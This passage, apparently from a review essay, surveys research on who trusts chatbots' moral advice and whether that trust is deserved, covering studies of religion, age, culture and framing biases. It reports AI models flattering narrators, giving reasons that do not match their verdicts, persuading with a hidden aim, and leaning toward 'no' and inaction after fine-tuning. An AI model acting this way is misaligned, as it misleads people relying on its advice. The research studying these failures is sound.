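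The chatbot's position is therefore the most plausible explanation. ChatGPT-5.5 rarely opposed anyone in the donation experiment, whereas the other advisors recommended or argued for something whether or not the participant agreed. Its advice might have had more effect if it had told everyone to give the full £97, as it did when the researchers questioned it directly.

The measured effect of advice also depends on what researchers compare. Assigning opposite verdicts to two groups measures the gap between them, which is larger than the effect of either verdict alone. Maier and colleagues compared averages, which can stay the same if people who planned to give a little give more and people who planned to give a lot give less. Conlon and Schwardmann found a pattern like this when they separated people by their initial leaning.

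Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other. Researchers could run the same lottery with one chatbot that argues for giving everything, one that argues for keeping everything and one with no instructions, and pay only half the participants according to their choices. They would need to record a provisional amount from every participant, including those who receive no advice, and look at how much each person's amount changed as well as the averages.

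## Who trusts AI moral judgment: differences between people and cultures

Averages also hide differences between kinds of people. Suppose Miriam asks a chatbot about moral questions far more often than her neighbour Anna does. Miriam may trust its judgment more. But she may just ask everybody for advice, or she may approve of its answers only because they match what she already believes. If she trusts the chatbot, rather than only agreeing with it, she should sometimes accept a verdict she dislikes.

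### Religious people ask chatbots more often

Religious leaders have warned against treating AI as a spiritual guide. Pope Leo XIV cautioned people against relying on it as an oracle, and an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch because of a public backlash. One might therefore expect religious people to avoid chatbots on moral questions. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found the opposite in two preregistered surveys of US adults, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September. (Helen Zheng, the first author, is not the Zheng who led the refusal experiment.)

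Both samples were balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. More than half of the participants were Christian, and about a quarter to a third were agnostic or atheist. Each survey included only four Muslims and four Jews, so the results mostly compare American Christians with Americans who have no religion.

Participants reported how often they prayed, attended services and asked a chatbot for moral advice, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Religious practice and asking chatbots correlated at 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, so practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation. After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice was associated with a 0.30-point higher score on the chatbot question in both surveys. By that estimate, someone who prays and attends services daily would score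 1.8 points higher than someone who never does either. Self-rated religiosity also predicted asking chatbots, but a little less strongly.

Zheng and colleagues considered several explanations. Religion may accustom people to seeking moral guidance, or encourage humility. It may also encourage a belief that moral truth is objective, in which case a machine could report it as well as a priest could. Believers may find it easier to imagine a mind without a body, or they may see something godlike in a system that is always available and seems to know everything.

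The surveys gave little support to two of these explanations. In the first survey, religious practice did not predict intellectual humility. In both surveys, it predicted belief in objective morality, but that belief had no detectable link with asking chatbots. The researchers then estimated how much of the association each remaining explanation could account for when they considered all of them together. The shares below come from their coefficients.

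| Explanation | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Asks many kinds of people and sources for moral advice | 71% | 45% |
| Sees chatbots as moral authorities | 21% | 23% |
| Other traits, such as open-mindedness about moral issues | About 0% | 2% |
| Unexplained | 8% | 30% |

The largest share of the difference between religious and nonreligious people is in use. Religious people sought moral advice more often from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and they seem to have added chatbots to these. Zheng and colleagues conclude that believers consult chatbots in addition to other advisers.

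The measurement may exaggerate that share. Participants used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", to report how often they prayed, asked chatbots and asked everyone else. Some people tend to choose high or low answers whatever the question, and this habit alone would make the three sets of answers correlate. But religious people might underreport asking a chatbot if they think their community would disapprove, which would hide part of the association.

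The evidence on trust is weaker. In the first survey, more religious participants agreed more that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral advice, even after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics. In the second survey, the same adjustment shrank the link from 0.16 to 0.07 points, and it was no longer detectable. The 23% in the table seems to be based on the unadjusted 0.16, because the analysis behind it used the same coefficient. The researchers also reworded the question for the second survey, from authorities "for giving accurate moral advice" to authorities "to give moral advice", which may have affected the answers.

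Neither survey can show whether religion caused any of this. Duke Fuqua's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes experiments that give better evidence on causation. The researchers randomly assigned half of their participants to experiences that brought God to mind, such as writing about what God meant to them. In a dental clinic's waiting room, they played either music that evoked God or secular music. Participants thinking about God were less averse to AI and more willing to consider its recommendations. But these were recommendations in general, and people who accept an AI's suggestion of what to buy may still reject its opinion on a moral question, such as whether to forgive a brother.

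### Whether chatbots share believers' values

Religious people could also ask chatbots more because they like the answers, but studies of the models' answers make this less likely. Three studies by a consortium of universities, reported in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), found that AI systems tend to leave out religious perspectives on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and guilt. The surveys can't test this explanation directly because they didn't show participants any advice.

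OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* reports that the researchers counted even a single mention of religion. Even by that standard, models mentioned religion less than people expected in every category. They were more likely to mention it in response to abstract questions about meaning or death than practical ones about marriage, addiction or family conflict. The researchers do not interpret this as anti-religious bias.

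A chatbot can leave religion out of its advice and still agree with religious people. It could advise a religious woman to forgive her brother without mentioning God, and she might find that the advice fits her faith perfectly. To separate agreement from trust, researchers would have to give believers some verdicts that follow their religious teaching and some that contradict it, then compare how credible they find the chatbot in each case.

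### Older and younger adults in Japan

Age is one of the few characteristics that researchers have studied by showing people an AI's moral arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 at Kobe University in Japan. Participants judged the switch and footbridge trolley cases on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate to sacrifice one person) to 6 (definitely appropriate). For each case, an experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the case again.

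Overall, 32.31% of participants changed sides on the switch case and 36.92% on the footbridge case. Tamura and colleagues counted a change of side whenever a rating crossed the middle of the scale, so moving from 3 to 4 was enough.

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, switch case | 23% (13 of 56) | 39% (29 of 74) |
| Changed sides, footbridge case | 32% (18 of 56) | 41% (30 of 74) |
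| Confidence in first answer, switch case (1 to 5) | 2.86 | 3.70 |
| Confidence in first answer, footbridge case (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 3.57 |
| Trust in the social benefit of AI (5 to 35) | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT | 84% | 12% |

Across both dilemmas, the difference in how often the two age groups changed sides was not quite significant (p = 0.08). On the switch case, older people also moved further along the scale than younger people, a statistically significant difference. This is odd because older people had been surer of their first answers, and less confident people changed sides more often on that case. After adjusting for confidence and several other factors, Tamura and colleagues estimated that older adults had 4.6 times the odds of changing sides on the switch case that younger adults had. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a plausible range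 of 1.4 to 15.5.

General trust in AI doesn't explain the age difference, because the two groups trusted AI about equally. Trust also didn't predict which participants changed sides, but with 130 participants, this is fairly weak evidence that it has no effect. On the switch case, the data are compatible with a typical difference in trust doubling the odds of changing sides, leaving them unchanged, or slightly lowering them. Having used a chatbot made no detectable difference, but only nine of the older adults had used one, so it is hard to separate the effect of age from that of unfamiliarity with the technology.

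Scores on an intelligence test predicted who changed sides only in the footbridge case. By the reported coefficient, someone who scored 15 points lower had about two and a half times the odds of changing sides. Tamura and colleagues suggest that older people with fewer mental resources use the chatbot's argument to save effort, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. But people choose to write reminders or use a calculator, whereas these participants had to read the argument aloud. It is at least as plausible that they found it hard to think of a reply on the spot. The older participants had an average IQ of 116, well above the norm of 100, so the study may understate the effect among older people in general.

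The arguments participants read could also explain part of the age difference. Most participants initially favoured the sacrifice in the switch case, so most then read an argument against it. Tamura and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults leaned more towards rule-based judgments, so the older participants may have found such an argument closer to their own values. Their response would then reflect agreement with the argument more than trust. However, the two age groups' first answers did not differ detectably, which counts against this explanation.

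The larger gap in the design is that no group reconsidered their answers without an argument, or after reading an argument credited to a human. Some people would have changed a rating of 3 to a 4 just because an experimenter asked them again, and older participants may have been more inclined to take the second request as a hint that they had been wrong. The researchers explained only afterwards that the AI had prepared arguments for both sides and had not judged anyone's answer to be wrong.

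### Distrust of other people

People may also turn to a chatbot because they have a low opinion of the alternatives. Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* reports a poll in which 40% of millennials and members of Generation Z said that advice from AI is as trustworthy as guidance from a pastor or minister. Barna conducted the research with Gloo, which has an interest in the subject because it sells technology to churches. The figure also doesn't show whether these respondents trust both sources or neither.

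In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who distrust other humans transfer their trust to an AI that seems more neutral or competent, which they call "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students at the Universidad de La Sabana in Colombia, 45 of them women, whom they would consult in 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on somebody. The students could choose an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest.

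Students chose an adult in 35% of cases, the AI in 28% and a peer in 25%. They preferred the AI mainly for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. In nine of the situations, the AI received about 74% of the choices. In statistical models of three situations where the AI was popular, students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

The figures don't support Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas's description of their models as performing strongly. The three models had areas under the curve of 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They predicted 61% to 71% of choices correctly. Judging by their precision and recall, though, about 80% of students chose the AI in each situation, so predicting "AI" for every student would have been more accurate than any of the models. Only about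 11 students in each situation chose anything else, which is very few people from whom to learn what distinguishes them.

A fourth model was better at identifying students in a group that chose AI relatively often (0.74), but that group still chose it in only 33% of cases, compared with 28% overall.

Even with a larger sample, the format would make deferred trust hard to establish. Students had to pick one adviser, so those who thought poorly of priests, peers and adults had little choice but the AI. They could prefer it to other people without any increase in their trust in it. The three situations in the models were also ones in which the AI was popular, so they were probably factual questions. The study therefore offers almost no evidence on whether people who distrust their friends believe a chatbot's moral verdicts. To test this, researchers would need to ask people to rate each adviser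 separately, show them a verdict and see whether those who trust humans least give the chatbot's verdict more weight.

### Politics, gender, education and experience

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites two earlier studies of general attitudes to AI, in which being male, young or well educated was associated with more positive attitudes or greater trust. In one of them, people's understanding of AI, their view of its risks and benefits, and their confidence in institutional safeguards explained more than these personal characteristics did.

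These patterns may not carry over to moral verdicts. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, younger participants trusted AI no more than older ones did, and the older ones were swayed more by its arguments. All of the younger participants were at university, so the experiment provides little evidence about education. The Colombian study included only ten men, too few to draw useful conclusions about gender. Zheng and colleagues recruited similar numbers of men and women to make the sample representative, not to compare them.

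Findings on experience are also mixed. Bigman and Gray found that people more familiar with computers that make moral decisions opposed them less, but Tamura and colleagues found that having used a chatbot did not predict how participants responded to one. In Zheng and colleagues' second survey, the link between religion and asking chatbots for moral advice did not detectably depend on how accessible people found chatbots for that purpose. Experience could go with either more or less trust, because people who like chatbots use them more, but people who use them more also see more of their mistakes.

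American liberals approved of most models' default answers more than conservatives did, most likely because they agreed with the answers more. The gap almost vanished when the answers were balanced. None of these studies tested whether liberals and conservatives would also give different credit to the same verdict on a private matter, such as Anna's weekend.

### Moral advice outside the United States

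Most experiments on AI moral advice, including the best-known comparisons of AI and human writing, have used American participants. The table lists the main evidence from other countries.

| Place | Participants | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,604 | Trust in human and AI advisors, including identical advice from each (Myers and Everett) | Less trust in the AI, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the second study |
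| Germany | 1,168, mostly students | ChatGPT's advice, credited to ChatGPT or to a moral expert (Wolff) | The label made no meaningful difference to choices |
| Russia | 165 | Scripted answers to dilemmas (Venerina and colleagues) | An AI voice giving reasons had about as much influence as six people |
| Japan | 130 | ChatGPT's arguments against people's own judgments (Tamura and colleagues) | 32% and 37% changed sides |
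| Hong Kong | 53 | Conversations with a chatbot that had a hidden aim (Teng and colleagues) | Ratings moved towards the chatbot's side |
| Malaysia | 758 | Impressions of chatbots as moral advisors (Liew and colleagues) | People who found chatbots likeable and intelligent thought them more capable of moral judgment |
| Colombia | 55 | Which adviser students would consult (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas) | Humans preferred in social and moral situations |

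The British and German results in the table may differ because the experiments measured different things. British participants distrusted AI advisors in experiments that measured trust, while the source of the advice did not affect German participants' choices. American participants show the same split between ratings and judgments when researchers measure both, so British and German people could respond to AI in the same way.

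None of these experiments gave the same verdict to people in two countries and compared how far they believed it. Several also measured something other than belief. The Malaysian and Colombian participants, for example, read no advice. A Chinese study described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* comes closer, because a chatbot gave its users a moral judgment. However, it measured whether users thought the chatbot had moral emotions and moral agency, which is related to, but different from, whether they thought its judgment was sound. Its participants came from an online panel and were relatively young, urban and highly educated, so they may not represent China's population.

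The Russian experiment shows how a cultural explanation can go wrong. Venerina and colleagues used a questionnaire to distinguish analytic thinkers, who focus on separate parts of a problem, from holistic thinkers, who consider the whole context. Of the 124 people they classified, 116 were holistic and only eight were analytic, too few to test whether thinking style made a difference. The researchers describe Russian culture as holistic and inclined to rule-based morality, and suggest that the AI's reasons moved people away from rules and towards utilitarian answers. But they also describe the answers they scripted for the AI as rule-based, in which case people who followed the AI would have moved towards rules.

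### Trust in AI, and the values people want from it

Surveys in many countries compare people's general trust in AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarise research in which people in Asian countries were more likely than others to consider AI beneficial to society, and mention work that found greater appreciation of machines in Asian than in Western countries. But Tamura and colleagues' data give some reason to be cautious about using such surveys to predict how people respond to a moral argument. If someone's general trust in AI doesn't predict whether its argument changes their mind, a country's average may not predict it either.

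General trust also has more than one component. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment in several countries, participants reported how much they trusted an AI system and whether they thought its information was correct. They also played a game in which they could send the AI some of 100 points. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the AI decided how much to return. For example, a participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and the AI received 120. If the AI then returned 60, the participant finished with 120.

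Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. Sending it a lot therefore meant relying on its fairness, which is closer to moral trust than to a belief that its information is correct. Still, trusting a chatbot to share its winnings is different from trusting its judgment on whether Anna wronged Ruth.

Other studies examine which values people want AI systems to follow. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia, and 205 in China, repeatedly chose between two AI systems with different traits, for use in medicine, finance or education. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the instructions. Some people wanted strong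 limits on what an AI would say, while others rejected them.

Their respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. Two people could therefore agree that a moral adviser should be truthful but disagree about whether a particular adviser is, because one treats professional consensus as evidence and the other distrusts it. Meanings can also differ between countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite discussions about AI in education in which Nigerian participants took "accessibility" to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. Average scores for "trustworthy" or "fair" in different countries may hide similar differences.

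The Moral Machine, the largest cross-country study of values for machines, was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

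Those visitors said what a machine should do, but nobody asked whether they would believe a machine's moral judgments. Their differences still matter for comparing credibility between countries. Suppose a chatbot advises saving a child instead of a pensioner, and readers in France rate the advice as more trustworthy than readers in Japan do. The French readers might trust AI more, or they might already have been more likely to favor saving the child. A comparison would need to adjust for agreement with the advice, as Myers and Everett did in Britain.

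## Whether the trust is deserved

Surveys and experiments can show who trusts a chatbot's moral verdicts, but not who is right to trust them. Nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions, so researchers can't count how many verdicts a model gets right, but they can check how it reaches them. Suppose Anna describes the weekend to a chatbot twice. If her second account adds that Ruth had asked never to share a house with her former partner again, the verdict should probably soften, because that fact matters. If she adds only that the weather was warm, or words her question differently, the verdict should stay the same. The chatbot's reasons should also support its verdict, and it should revise the verdict when she offers a good argument but not when she merely insists.

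A chatbot could pass all these tests and still be wrong, just as a bigot can be consistent. But failing them is a good reason for distrust. ChatGPT failed when rewording a question reversed its verdict on sacrificing one person to save five.

### One question asked two ways

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates one such failure. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If you ask an LLM whether to leave the call and help, and the answer is no, the advice is to stay. If you ask whether to stay on the call rather than help, and the answer is again no, the advice is to leave. The wording of the question has reversed the advice, even though the situation is the same.

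*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models lean towards answering "no". The researchers tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 alongside human participants. For dilemmas based on r/AmITheAsshole, they asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

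The models also showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Someone who hates a job that helps many people and asks whether to stay would almost always be advised to stay. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent forms and compared the models with 474 new participants.

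*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some biases help people decide well, and that choosing which to remove from a model is itself an ethical decision. This is a reasonable defence of omission bias, since a chatbot that has been told only one side of a story has grounds for recommending caution, but a poor defence of the bias towards "no", which can favour acting or not acting depending on how the user phrases the question.

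### The same dispute, told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit them in three ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first person or the third. Persuasive edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault.

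The table shows how often each model's verdict differed from its usual verdict on the original post. The second column gives the share of posts on which the model's verdict varied across three readings of the unedited text. The last column comes from 100 unedited posts given to the models without an instruction to pick a verdict.

| Model | Same text, three readings | Surface edit | Point-of-view edit | Persuasive edit | No instructions |
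|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 69% |

At least three of the four models changed their verdicts on one story about a relationship after an edit that only added a sentence saying the day had been unusually warm for the season. Such cases were rare, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the effect of surface edits as mostly noise, because on average verdicts varied about as much between readings of an unchanged text. But GPT-4.1's verdicts changed almost twice as often after a surface edit as they varied without one. The comparison also favors the models, because three readings have more chances to disagree than one edited text has to depart from the usual verdict.

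In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a story changed 24.3% of the models' verdicts, far more than noise can explain, but the retellings may also have changed the moral facts. In one story, the narrator had kept an old gaming chair after an ex said to keep it. At least three models changed their verdicts when the story was about "the main person" instead of "I". But the retelling quoted in the paper calls the ex a partner and omits the break-up, which could affect who has a claim to the chair. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 edited posts and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems.

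Persuasive remarks sometimes worked against the narrator. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When Gemini replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A purely sycophantic model would have sided with him. The events were the same in both versions, but a human listener might also take the remark as evidence of how he treats her, so this change of verdict is harder to call a mistake than the one about the weather.

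Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other person. Models are therefore least dependable on disputes like Anna's, where blame is unclear and advice would be most useful. In 58% of all changes, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse.

The last column matters most for ordinary users, who seldom ask for a verdict from a fixed list. When models received only the story, the share of replies blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Another model classified these free-form replies, and some of the changes may be labelling errors, since two people who classified a sample agreed on only 66% of it. The drop in blame is still too large to dismiss, so a model that looks impartial in a benchmark may be much gentler with Anna.

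Four models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the tests that varied the instructions. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Inconsistency also makes it harder to say what a model's moral views are. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about those answers do not hold up. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that verdicts can reverse when a question contains a negation, that models sound confident either way, and that the reasons they state may not match the verdict. Reading a model's reasons is therefore not always a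 reliable way to check its verdict.

### Steady verdicts and disputed ones

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model that made its moral verdicts more consistent but not better. The researchers trained the model on moral argument, using its own scores as the reward. On ambiguous dilemmas, changing the order of the options reversed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the researchers presented disputes from both sides, the trained model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted users' assumptions slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

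Sensitivity to the right facts is harder to test, because researchers must first decide which facts are relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that change people's moral judgments, including how close the people involved are to each other and how the question frames the outcome. Most people would say that closeness should matter and framing shouldn't, but a model that copied human judgment perfectly would be influenced by both.

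Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) also used human judgment as the standard in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum, each judged by about 32 commenters, and asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. They then measured the difference between the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. If 55% of commenters and 89% of a model's answers accept the behaviour, the difference is 0.34.

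The average difference between the models' judgments and the commenters' was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. It was small where commenters agreed but reached about 0.34 for GPT models where commenters were evenly split, and the models usually chose "acceptable". The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

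This is weaker evidence of bad advice than it looks. The commenters were different people, whereas the repeated answers came from one model, and we don't expect a thoughtful friend to vary their verdict to reflect the range of public opinion. On evenly split dilemmas, a model that tossed a coin would match the commenters better than any model in the study. The finding is more useful as a warning that users don't hear how much people disagree. If Anna's case divides people almost equally, a chatbot that confidently clears her doesn't tell the user that about half of them would have blamed her.

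### Believing a moral verdict because someone says so

Even if a chatbot's verdicts were perfectly reliable, it might still be wrong for Anna to believe that she wronged Ruth just because the chatbot said so. Most people accept a historian's word that Constantine XI was the last Byzantine emperor, but many philosophers think it is worse to accept someone's word on right and wrong. Landes and colleagues set out three arguments for this view.

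Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Someone who knows only that stealing from a friend is wrong can't explain why to others or work out what to do in a new case. Iskra Fileva argues that members of a community owe one another the effort of moral reasoning. People who leave it to others are free-riding, and if the authority they rely on is mistaken, nobody will notice. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue that virtue takes practice. A person who becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend said so behaves well without seeing what is wrong with eating meat.

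Paulina Sliwa took the opposite view in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), and there is a good case for it. A student who memorises facts about Byzantium doesn't understand why it fell either, so the lack of understanding isn't specific to moral testimony. Anna is also a biased judge of her own conduct, and if she refuses to rely on anyone else, her bias goes uncorrected. Ruth might well prefer an apology that Anna doesn't fully understand to none, and Anna may even come to see the reason for it while making it. Fileva herself objects to deference in many cases but not all.

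The arguments for deference concern whether the right thing gets done, and most objections are about what the person who defers fails to gain, so both can be true. Which matters more depends on whether Anna wants to settle one dispute or get better at handling others like it.

Deferring to a source makes sense only if it is reliable. Anna has watched her friends treat people well or badly for years, but she has no such record for a chatbot, whose verdict may depend on how she phrases the question. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) argue that moral judgment means applying values that people acquire by living among others, so anyone who asks a chatbot for a verdict is treating it as human in that respect, perhaps without realising.

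GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models explicitly refused none of the 690 simulated requests for verdicts. Gemini gave an outright verdict about 65% of the time, while the others more often discussed the dispute without giving one. The models therefore did little to correct the assumption. A model with no values or views of its own could still help Anna if it accurately predicted what impartial, well-informed people would say, but present models have not been shown to do this for disputed cases.

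Fileva's worry about the community is also more serious if millions of people consult the same few models. A bias towards inaction in a popular chatbot could affect everyone who asks it for advice, many more people than a misguided priest could affect in one parish.

### Advisors that ask questions

Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic advisor, which guides users by questioning them and would avoid some of these problems. In Lara and Deckers's version, the system would supply relevant facts, ask what users mean by their moral terms, and point out contradictions and biases. It would keep asking users why, and whether their reasons are the best ones. Once users had decided, it would advise them on how to carry out the decision.

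Such an advisor does not need to be as reliable as one that issues verdicts. Landes and colleagues describe two scientists with a running joke in which one tells the other that she has botched her statistics. One day the joke prompts her to check, and she finds a real mistake. Her colleague knew nothing about it, but she could verify the error herself. Similarly, a chatbot's question about what Ruth knew beforehand could help Anna even if the chatbot's own verdict would have been worthless.

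Landes and colleagues also describe the practical difficulties. Thinking hard about one's own conduct is tiring, and having one's inconsistencies exposed can be infuriating. Users must think seriously about the questions without treating them as instructions. Some questions are in effect instructions, such as asking a diner whether they are sure about ordering steak instead of the vegan pizza. Developers usually try to make assistants save people effort, but an assistant that asks these questions would require it.

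Another objection is that someone who must decide tonight may need an answer more than a lesson. Good questions could also help a clever user build a better excuse. Anna, for example, could respond to a challenge by repairing her argument instead of changing her mind.

Landes and colleagues did not test whether users would accept such an advisor, and none of the experiments described so far compared one with a chatbot that gives verdicts. The closest evidence is mixed. Students trusted Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot, but when people could choose an AI for a personal dilemma, a small majority picked the sycophantic one. Neither experiment shows how people react to persistent questions.

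### Whether ratings track these qualities

Most of the evidence that people find AI moral advice credible comes from ratings of single answers. These ratings can't measure consistency, because a reader who sees one answer can't know whether rewording the question would have reversed it. People do seem to value consistency when they can see it, as Myers and Everett's participants did when they compared several answers from each advisor. Readers can always see an answer's tone, but it can mislead them. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling a story in the third person made the models' explanations sound more certain, although it added no evidence.

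When researchers have compared participants' ratings with a rough measure of quality, the two have often not matched. Participants trusted an assistant that held firm against false claims less than an ordinary one, and they called flattering chatbots objective.

Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and "no", but the version without that fine-tuning and the one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that adjusting the model to what its company and users considered good behaviour had introduced the biases, and that people's ratings are not enough to detect them. The comparison can't show that readers prefer biased answers, because it covers one family of models and fine-tuning a chatbot changes many things at once.

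Maier also said that the study did not examine how users react to the biased advice. Nobody seems to have shown people a chatbot's contradictory answers to two wordings of their own moral question and then measured their trust. Anna could try the first half of that experiment herself by asking a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave Ruth out and then, in a new conversation, whether she was right to.
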